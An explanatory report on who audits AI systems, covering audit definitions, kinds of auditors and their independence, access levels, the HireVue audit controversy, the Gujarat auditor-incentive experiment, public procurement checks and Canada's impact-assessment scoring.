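# Who audits AI systems, from procurement to deployment and regulation

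## What an AI audit is, who takes part and when it can happen

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. Employers commission audits of the software that screens their job applicants, journalists test risk scores that courts rely on, and state audit offices examine how ministries use algorithms. The practice is young, and people with very different powers still use the word "auditing" for quite different kinds of work.

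*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the present use of the word "audit" to three older traditions. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditing grew out of the dangerous workplaces of the Industrial Revolution and compares what a business does with what its own policies and the law require. Social scientists use "audit study" for a kind of field experiment. In one well-known experiment, researchers answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés and varied the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to bring a callback than those with black-sounding names. A financial auditor examines a client's books with the client's cooperation, whereas the résumé experiment depended on employers not knowing about it. AI auditing uses both approaches, which probably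 explains much of the disagreement over who counts as an auditor.

### The five parts of an audit

*Auditing AI*, a recent open-access MIT Press book by the eleven-member Marquand House Collective, attempts a common definition. The Collective defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, on its web page about the book, also titled *Auditing AI* (2026), describes it as a roadmap for using audits to change products and policy. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) starts from the Collective's definition and then asks who does the audit, what for, how and when.

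The definition covers what an auditor does but not who the auditor is or who receives the result. Older definitions help fill these gaps. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) defines an auditor as someone who works to a specific set of criteria and gives findings to the auditee, the public or another actor such as a regulator or court. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an independent assessment, an identified target, articulated expectations and the aim of accountability. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that an audit rests on evidence. Together, these definitions give an audit five parts: an auditor, an auditee (the organisation whose system or conduct is examined), criteria, evidence, and a body that can act on the report.

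An early case has all five elements. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa recounts the history of SABRE, a booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960 for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept dropping out of the search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". The rivals were the auditors, American was the auditee, the search results were the evidence and the Board was the body that could act. The rivals' criterion was neutral listings, but American's president replied, in effect, that the company had built the system to favour its own flights. Neutral listings became a rule only with the ban.

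Criteria for AI audits can still range from a loose list of ethical principles to an exact test like the four-fifths rule in US hiring, which Birhane and colleagues mention. Under that rule, a group's selection rate is suspect when it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate.

### What sets an audit apart from other checks

An evaluation measures what a system does. Benchmarks are evaluations, and so is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes testing, which generates evidence about a model, from audits, certification and conformity assessment, which check a claim that someone is already making. An audit often includes an evaluation, but it also needs a claim to test and some separation between the tester and the builder.

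An impact assessment is more open-ended than an audit, which checks a product against expectations that have already been specified. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an impact assessment as an inquiry into how a deployment may affect people, including the trade-offs behind the decision to release. The assessed organisation usually carries out the assessment itself. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), records a proposal that government should require internal impact assessments for high-risk systems rather than independent audits.

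Certification is a formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets a published standard. It may be based on an audit. Accreditation applies to the certifiers themselves. In the Dubai International Financial Centre, for example, the data protection commissioner accredits the bodies that certify AI systems. A conformity assessment establishes, before a product is sold, that it meets legal requirements. Under the EU AI Act, the provider may carry out the assessment itself in some cases, while others require an approved outside organisation, called a "notified body". Whether a conformity assessment is also an audit therefore depends on who performs it.

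A product team that runs its own model through a long series of safety tests before launch would not qualify as an auditor under Birhane and colleagues' definition. They accept an auditor who shares an employer with the engineers, but only if the auditor is operationally distinct from the team that built the system. Diakopoulos would call the product team's work an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. The tests may still be excellent, since nobody has better access to the model, but only its builders vouch for the result.

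It is less clear whether a journalist who tests a public tool is conducting an audit. Reporters at ProPublica analysed a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Costanza-Chock and colleagues treat this as a leading example of an audit. Raji and colleagues say such work plays a critical role in exposing harm but is not conventionally counted as auditing. The five parts of an audit support the first view. ProPublica had a named target, a criterion (whether false alarms fall equally on both groups) and systematic evidence, and courts and legislators could act on the findings. None of the five parts requires the auditee's consent. A reporter who typed in a few prompts and printed the worst answer would not have conducted an audit, because they would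 have lacked a method and a stated criterion.

A firm that confirms only that a developer has a risk policy, a data sheet and a signed release form, and never runs the system, has audited record-keeping. Its evidence can't support any claim about how the model behaves. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's outputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine how a provider manages quality. Process-oriented audits are legitimate, and safety auditors have long relied on them, but Mökander warns from the history of safety audits that they can become box-ticking and give people a false sense of security. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, another part of the same US report, says an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance, which the firm's document check could not do. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert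 and colleagues, 2026) finds that few existing resources cover both the process of building a system and the outcomes it produces.

Much of the work called AI auditing would probably not meet these tests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on one type, audits of system integration, which examine how a model, its data, its interface and its surroundings work together. Most testing looks at the model alone. The reviewers screened 4,259 documents, kept 58 and compared them with practice in aerospace, where integration audits are mandatory. In aerospace, an independent external auditor follows a recognised standard and uses system-level tests to look for system-level faults. The 58 documents all covered system-level testing, because the reviewers had selected for it, but most fell short on auditor independence and the use of a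 recognised standard. Nearly 75% used an internal approach, over half specified no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification. Responsibility tended to be spread across several roles, including developers, so "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". The reviewers conclude that these audits "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits".

The review is good evidence of how loosely researchers use the word "audit", but it is weaker evidence about firms that sell audits. About two-thirds of the documents propose or conceptualise an audit rather than apply an existing method. The searches date from November 2024, drew mainly on academic databases and left out the standards of the main international bodies.

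### Four kinds of auditor, and the trouble with "third-party"

An internal auditor is a unit inside the audited organization that did not build the system it checks. It has the best access to the system but rarely publishes its findings. In one case that became public in 2018, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

A hired auditor is a separate firm or body that works under an agreement with the auditee, usually for pay. The consultancy ORCAA did this for HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. An outside auditor has no contract with the auditee. Examples include ProPublica, academic researchers and civil society groups who choose their own targets.

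A public auditor, such as a court of audit, a comptroller or an inspector general, is a state body with legal power to examine other public bodies. Unlike public auditors, regulators have powers over private companies. They may carry out an audit, order one or act on one done by someone else.

The literature uses these names inconsistently, especially "third-party". Raji and colleagues reserve it for an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically to do the audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use it for people with no contractual relationship to the target, which would exclude that non-profit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it for independent experts with deep, secure access to a company's non-public information, which requires an agreement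 or a legal right. For Raji and colleagues, a "second-party" auditor is the customer or someone the customer hires, while for Costanza-Chock and colleagues it is a contractor of the audited company. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including an outside firm.

The label has commercial value, so its ambiguity matters. When pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", many researchers objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees had co-authored it.

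*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits by who controls the auditor rather than by what the audit is called. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by a separate organisation that the auditee pays. The highest grade is for an auditor whom another party appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access. The paper places most of today's "third-party" algorithmic audits in the third of these four grades. The scale measures control and money, so a high grade does not guarantee that the auditor asked the right questions.

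### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only put inputs into a system and observe the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training), and so attack the model more effectively or retrain it to see what changes. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model: training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) defines these three kinds of access and argues that the first is not enough for a rigorous audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) draws the lines slightly differently, counting source code and the training procedure as white-box. It argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because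 it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can check whether a chatbot gives wrong legal information just by asking it many questions. But Diakopoulos notes that having a language model's weights helps an auditor find out whether further training would remove its safeguards.

Readers of an audit report need to know what kind of access the auditor had, but they often cannot find out. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal for a standard disclosure form, analyzed existing evaluation reports and found that most omit the level and type of access, as well as the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

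### When an audit can happen

An audit can take place when an organisation buys a system (procurement), when a developer builds and releases it, when a deployer uses it on people or in its own work, and when an authority enforces the law. The stages overlap. For example, a city may buy software that has been on the market for years, so a check before it signs the contract takes place long after the developer released the software but before the city uses it on residents.

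| Stage | Who can audit | On what authority |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The buyer, or a firm the buyer engages; a hired auditor whose report the seller supplies | Tender conditions and contract terms |
| Development and release | Internal auditor; hired auditor; for some products, an approved body or regulator | Management's mandate; an agreement with the developer; product law |
| Use | Internal or hired auditor; outside auditor; public auditor, where the deployer is a public body | Company policy, contract or an audit law; for outsiders, only what the public can reach; statute |
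| Enforcement | Regulator, or an expert whom a regulator or court appoints | Legal powers to investigate; court orders |

Bargaining power changes from stage to stage. Before signing a contract, a buyer can refuse to proceed without an audit report, and Metaxa hopes that ordinary purchasers will start to do so. Outsiders can do little during development. Diakopoulos notes that external auditors take part before deployment only if the developer invites them or the law requires it. After release, anyone can test a public tool, but it may already have done harm.

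Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems change constantly, so a finding that was accurate at the time of the audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each audit report to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

Not every system needs an independent audit at every stage, and sometimes a developer's own testing is enough. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns a proposal for licensed bodies to verify AI tools, calls for deciding before any engagement whether the tool needs evaluation in its particular use and whether an independent body has to do it. The answers depend on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be and whether existing oversight can already assess the system.

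### From a report to accountability

An audit produces information, but making somebody answer for the findings takes a person or body with the power or the will to act. Metaxa's group recently tested chatbots on US abortion law. Average accuracy was about 78% across the states, but it was 99% in Vermont and only 44% in North Dakota, where restrictions are heavier. A developer could use those results to correct its model, but the researchers had no power to make it do so. The UK Information Commissioner's Office does have enforcement powers, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites its fine against TikTok for misusing children's data as an example.

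That outcome is not typical. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society. They found that only a subset led to results such as a product recall, a redesign or a policy change. Audits also miss some harms entirely, because those harms build up slowly or are hard to measure.

An audit report can work against accountability if the organization being audited controls what the public learns from it. Critics use the term "audit-washing" for cases where a company cites an audit as proof of good conduct but changes little. After ORCAA audited HireVue, critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results and of putting the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement, which left few outsiders able to compare it with the company's account.

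## What makes an internal or hired auditor independent

HireVue chose ORCAA, paid it, helped decide what it would examine and then announced the result. Each step gave the company a different kind of influence over the audit, and a contract could remove one kind without removing the others. It therefore helps to ask separately who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who may publish the findings, who checks the auditor's work, and whether the auditor helped build what it audits.

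*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, compares 13 audit schemes in other fields, from organic food labels to nursing homes, on five design features: the choice of target and scope, the auditor's independence (selection, payment and rotation), the auditor's privileges (such as access and legal protection), professional standards, and what has to happen after the audit. Clients often pick and pay their own auditors, as companies do for organic labels, children's products and financial statements. The researchers worry more about cases where the auditee also decides the scope and the access, and has little duty to act afterwards. They think a third-party audit may then be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

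An audit's scope can matter as much as its fee. Pymetrics helped frame the questions for its own audit. A company has less room to shape a question taken from the law, so Raji and colleagues would ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, not simply whether it is biased. An auditor that also builds systems or advises clients may end up judging its own work or protecting a larger contract. Arthur Andersen sold Enron consulting as well as audits, and Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Most of the research Raji and colleagues cite also links selling other services to less independent audits. For example, emissions-testing garages with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the standard. But one study of expert reports for takeover targets found no such effect.

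### Internal audit, stage by stage

An internal auditor is chosen and paid by the company being audited. The company can still give the auditor some distance from the product team and a procedure that nobody can skip when a launch date is near. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) presents such a procedure. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper illustrates the procedure with two imaginary clients of a software consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

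The audit starts with scoping. The auditors establish what the system is for and which principles the company has promised to follow, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly work with the system itself at this stage. The photo booth seems unlikely to do worse than disappoint a customer, while an error by the screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

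In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for what, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the foreseeable ways a design can fail. The photo booth looks less harmless at this stage, because its smile detector may exclude autistic people or people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

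In the third stage, artifact collection, the auditors check whether the product team has written a datasheet, which describes how the training data was created, and a model card, which gives the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes make the team write them. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

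In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways the mapping suggested, and they rank each risk by likelihood and severity. In the last stage, reflection, they compare the results with the company's principles. The auditors and engineers agree on a repair plan, and the auditors write a summary report backed by a file of the audit's documents and decisions. The photo booth can go ahead once the team has dealt with the risks, for instance by retraining the model on more varied faces and making the automatic trigger optional. The consultancy may cancel the screening tool.

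This procedure makes it harder to leave something out unnoticed, because a missing document leaves a gap in the file. But the clients are invented, so the example can't show how often internal auditors stop a real product. The auditors also use the company's own principles as their criteria, and the framework does not cover which systems to audit. The paper acknowledges that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit".

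### What reporting to the board changes

Under that framework, the auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team, and leaders committed to a launch could shelve the findings. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a unit independent of senior management that reports directly to the board, usually to its audit committee. Executives would then no longer control whether findings about their decisions reach the board, which can overrule them. The board would also get its own view of the risks, and whistleblowers could take their concerns to the unit.

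An internal audit unit would work for the company, and the public might not learn anything. Schuett accepts that senior management can capture such a unit and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the choice between in-house and outside staff as a trade-off between information security and independence.

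There is some reason to take the risk of capture seriously. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues point to Google, which dismissed researchers on an internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, and to Facebook, which reportedly suppressed internal warnings about bias and misinformation. Neither case shows what difference a reporting line to the board would have made. Formal distance also has a drawback. An internal audit lead at a social media company, interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, called the risk and compliance department the safest place for the team but also the worst, because "everybody hates working with" it.

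### Why a client's money might bend the report

For hired auditors the main worry is money. The argument that an auditor will report too favourably on a client who selects and pays it has four premises:

1. The auditor lives on fees and wants the client to hire it again.
2. The client gains from a favourable report and loses from a bad one.
3. The client can tell lenient auditors from strict ones and is free to switch.
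4. Nothing else, such as a penalty or a damaged reputation, would cost the auditor more than losing the client.

If all four conditions hold, strict auditors lose business and lenient ones gain it, even if nobody lies deliberately. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

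Few people would dispute the first premise. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) offers some evidence from AI on the second. In it, ORCAA's founder, Cathy O'Neil, says her firm most often fails to get a job because a company's lawyers fear finding a problem the company can't fix and losing "plausible deniability". Car inspections support the third premise, since owners tend not to return to stations that fail their cars. It is less certain for AI, because confidentiality agreements hide most audit reports and a new client may not know which firms are lenient. Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise, since accreditation, liability and reputation could all make it false.

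### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one.

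| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges remeasure a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

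A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. The usual fee was lower, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the engineering colleges remeasure pollution at plants in both groups. In the ordinary audits, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as compliant, but 59% were over the limit when remeasured. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to look compliant without drawing attention.

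The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Part of that comes from a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall came mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants cut pollution where an accurate report was likely to lead to a penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just over it.

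### How far the result carries over to AI

The experiment changed how auditors were selected, who paid them, how much they were paid and how their results were checked, all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that these payments helped on their own, but that comparison was not randomised. *Outsider Oversight* cites the experiment as evidence about who pays, and describes the pool as government-distributed money. This reads too much into the experiment, because separate payment was only one of the changes, and the researchers expect that higher fees without monitoring would have changed little. They also measured only two years, and the colleges doing the repeat checks might in time have begun to collude with the auditors.

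Some AI audits are harder to check than Gujarat's pollution audits, which used numerical limits and let a second team repeat a reading at the same outlet, usually within a couple of weeks. A second auditor with the same data can recalculate a selection rate by sex or race, but can't check an audit based on interviews about fairness in the same way. A model may also have changed before anyone repeats the test. Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. In 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, told The Markup that only 10 to 20 reputable firms reviewed algorithms. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of longer than a year may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs.

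The same auditors reported differently when their incentives changed, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI audits. They evidently knew how to report more accurately, so a code of ethics or better training would not necessarily have had the same effect.

### Access, expertise and accreditation

Hired auditors can argue that they see things other people can't. The auditors of pymetrics examined the company's source code and tested the system on deliberately biased data, which an outsider would struggle to do. Working with a client for a long time also builds expertise, but it seems to make auditors more lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, cited by Raji and colleagues, found that auditors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before.

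Being hired gives an auditor less of an advantage in access than it might seem. In the survey for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 58% of hired auditors reported lacking access to data or technical details they needed, compared with 50% of outside auditors and none of the internal ones. No group had more than 16 people, so the gap between hired and outside auditors means little, but the responses do show that a contract doesn't guarantee access. Auditors can also get access without being chosen by the client. In the United States, a regulator selects and pays for nursing home inspections, and the inspectors see clinical records.

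Accreditation and liability are stronger safeguards, because they expose an auditor to penalties for a false report. In every scheme in *Outsider Oversight* where the client selects and pays a third-party auditor, an official body must also accredit that auditor. Inspection also seems to help, since financial auditors whom the US accounting oversight board could inspect produced better audits than those it could not. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes Raji's plan for a similar board for AI, which would certify auditors and set audit standards. Brundage and colleagues would add public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between an auditor and its client, and limits on selling other services.

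Gujarat's experience is evidence against relying on licences alone. Its auditors already needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their certificates over inaccurate reports. Many filed false readings anyway, and the regulator reviewed most audits only as a formality. Liability probably has the same weakness, since nobody can sue over an error that a confidentiality agreement keeps hidden. Accreditation might substitute for separate payment if someone regularly rechecks the auditors' results, but probably not otherwise.

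Auditors sometimes value their reputation more than the fee and criticize the company that hired them. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report in 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights", according to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted.

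### What auditors want made mandatory

*Who Audits the Auditors?* shows what people in and around the profession would like the law to require. For their field scan, the researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed 10 leading figures and received 152 survey responses. The paper came out in 2022, the year before New York City's law on hiring tools took effect.

Of the respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all systems. Mandatory disclosure of results was supported by 82%, about half of whom wanted the full code, method and outcomes disclosed, and the rest only the key figures. Respondents ranked mandatory audits first among 13 possible rules, followed by notifying people when an automated system makes decisions about them, and then systematic reporting of harm. They ranked formal accreditation of auditors near the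 bottom, although the researchers recommend formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation.

These figures describe the wider field more than its auditors. Only 56 of the 152 had ever taken part in an audit, and 90 were in the United States. People who sell audits also stand to gain from a law that makes companies buy them. The auditors' accounts of their own work seem more informative. Most (80%) had recommended changes that the auditee never made, and 65% had no commitment from auditees to fix problems within a set time. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, four linked to any results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more.

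Requiring audits by law would help with the reluctance O'Neil describes, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. Audits in Gujarat were mandatory, and plants still shopped for lenient auditors.

### HireVue and the charge of audit-washing

The German Marshall Fund also applies the charge of audit-washing to audits that lack clear standards. HireVue's audit is hard to classify as audit-washing because the auditor, ORCAA, was fairly open about the limits of its work. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one product, a set of ready-made assessments that score and rank early-career candidates on recorded answers and games, and excludes the custom assessments that HireVue designs for particular clients. ORCAA also warned that the case it studied was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

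In its press release, HireVue (2021) called the same case "a representative use case" and quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It did not mention the warning or open concerns such as whether a candidate's accent affects the score.

HireVue rejects the criticism. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case, and that the two had chosen one that overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. HireVue also said it had made the report publicly available and had not limited ORCAA's access. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, chief executive Kevin Parker disputes that the company mischaracterised the audit. But Parker, ORCAA and the critic Alex Engler agree that the industry needs to change, and Parker would welcome a standard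 definition of "algorithmic audit".

The audit did lead to changes. HireVue's software set aside some video answers for a human to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that it did so at different rates for different ethnic groups. Very short answers, which minority candidates gave more often, were a key cause. HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, and the gap closed. ORCAA does not report whether candidates fared better as a result, and it relied on HireVue's word that the company had made the changes.

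ORCAA's own finding that the assessments "work as advertised" is also open to question, because it rests on thin evidence. ORCAA read documents, interviewed people affected by the system and met HireVue's experts. According to The Markup, it did not examine the code or the training data. HireVue's press release also promised further collaboration with ORCAA to improve its products, and the prospect of more work is a known threat to an auditor's independence.

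None of this shows that ORCAA softened its findings to please a client. The clearest fault is the word "representative", which contradicts ORCAA's report and appeared in an announcement that HireVue controlled. A simple contract term letting the auditor publish its own summary, or correct the client's, would have dealt with the problem. When The Markup asked about the HireVue audit, O'Neil said she could not comment.

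## Checks before a public body buys an AI system

A public body gains nothing from a flattering audit of an AI system it buys, because it will have to use that system. Before it signs the contract, while its staff and records don't yet depend on the vendor, it can demand evidence, run its own tests and secure a right to audit the system later.

A public body has less leverage over a vendor once it has signed the contract. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees involved in buying or governing technology in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Several regretted the terms of a contract because a system's harms appeared only after the city had begun to use it, and cities often did not renegotiate. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor learned that its contract allowed five support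 calls. Five of the seven cities couldn't build AI themselves, so purchasing was their main chance to influence the systems they used. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to consider data portability and interoperability to avoid depending on a single vendor.

### Who can check what

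A full purchase gives different people a chance to check the system at different points.

| Step | What the buyer can check | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whether the problem calls for AI, and whom a wrong result would hurt | The department that wants the tool, with privacy and legal staff |
| Market research | What vendors claim, and whether anyone else has tested it | Technical staff, with help from other buyers |
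| Tender | Whether vendors will disclose training data, test results and known limits | Procurement officers, who write the questions |
| Evaluation | Whether the answers are true and good enough | Technical and privacy staff, or a hired assessor |
| Contract | Whether the buyer gets audit rights, logs and notice of updates | Legal and procurement staff |
| Acceptance test | Whether the delivered system works on the buyer's own cases | Technical staff and future users, or a hired assessor |
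| Renewal | Whether it still works, and what the vendor has changed | The same people, using logs and complaints |

The vendor supplies evidence at nearly every step, but the buyer's staff or a hired assessor audits the system and can check the vendor's claims against the conditions of the tender.

Ordinary procurement does not necessarily include a check of the AI model itself. In one city, ten employees scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team, then picked three vendors for a live demonstration. Neither criterion would reveal a biased model. The usual IT review covers security, ease of use and compatibility with existing software, but Johnson and colleagues found that it did not typically cover whether a model measures what it is supposed to measure, or whether its training data resemble the cases it will be used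 on.

It also matters whether buyers have to consult the reviewers. In one city, every employee had to request an IT review before buying software, but in another, departments such as the police and the public schools could buy technology without consulting IT.

### Questionnaires, trials and contract terms

The simplest method is to ask the vendor. Several cities have borrowed questions from the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that share documents for buying AI. Vendors use the form to describe what data they trained the system on, under what conditions they tested it, how well it performed and what they have done about fairness, robustness and explainability. Johnson and colleagues heard of vendors that did not volunteer even basic information. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

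When a public body uses a checklist to buy an AI system, someone has to judge the answers. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied two sets of questions and requirements for government buyers, one from the Canadian government and one from the World Economic Forum. They spoke to officials who had seen the checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They also asked a Harvard machine learning laboratory to think of ways a vendor could follow the Forum's guidelines as written and still defeat their purpose.

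The laboratory found several ways a vendor could evade questions. A vendor could say that its model is too complex to explain, although a simpler model might be just as accurate. It could also describe the patients in the data behind a vaccine-priority model by age, sex, race and insurance status, but leave out how many had weak immune systems or worked on the front line. A generalist might accept either answer. The exercise shows that such evasion is possible, but it didn't measure how often vendors attempt it.

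Accuracy figures can also mislead. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending is 80% accurate for both Black and white defendants. If all its errors overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants, the tool discriminates, even though the vendor can truthfully report equal accuracy. Zick and colleagues use a case like this to argue that a checklist, like a pilot's, serves as a reminder for an expert and cannot replace one.

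A trial on the buyer's own data provides evidence that the vendor did not select. The buyer runs past cases with known outcomes through the system and compares the errors across groups. It should set the pass mark beforehand, or a disappointing result may start to look acceptable. The buyer should also scrutinize the past cases. Zick and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that estimates how ill people are from their past use of healthcare. It can predict use accurately for every group, and so pass a trial that measures only that accuracy, but still direct too little care to people who had trouble getting treatment before.

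Trials can be difficult to get. The cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. One way round this is a short paid pilot with a right to withdraw, provided the pilot itself is reviewed. A good result also won't stay valid indefinitely. If doctors start to screen younger patients for cancer, for example, a tumour detector will receive images unlike those it was trained on, even if the model hasn't changed.

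The contract needs to cover what happens after the purchase. The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement, a ready-made addendum, requires the vendor to prepare a plan for AI incidents, remedy them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Logs let the buyer reconstruct what the system did, and may help a public audit office that examines the purchase years later. Without such terms, the buyer may have to improvise. Staff in one city had to devise their own measures of whether its gunshot detection system still worked, because the vendor shared no evaluations and offered no guidance on how to do one.

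### Canada's impact assessment and peer review

Canada's federal government combines a scored questionnaire with outside review. Its Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for departments, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, whether a department buys or builds the system. The department must complete the questionnaire, called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before using the system.

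The assessment has several dozen questions about risk, including the type of decision, the people affected and the source of the data. Several dozen more cover what the department has done to reduce the risk. The department's points for risk, as a percentage of the maximum, give a raw impact score. If its points for mitigation reach at least 80% of their own maximum, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The final score determines the impact level, and each level has its own duties. The duties described below are those in the Treasury Board's April 2023 revision of the rules.

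| Level | Score | Expected effect | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, and brief | None | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one expert | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts | A human |

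The peer reviewer may come from another government body, a university, a non-profit organisation or a specialist firm under contract. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system is put into use. When a department licenses proprietary software, the directive requires the government to keep the right to access it, test it and let outsiders audit it where necessary.

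One weakness of the scoring is that it relies on the department's own answers. A system with a raw score of 55% is at Level III, so a human has to make the final decision. If the department reports enough mitigation, the score falls below 50% and that requirement no longer applies. The department also chooses its reviewer, much as a company hires its own auditor. Zick and colleagues warn that agencies may have little incentive to report a risk that would bring them more work and scrutiny.

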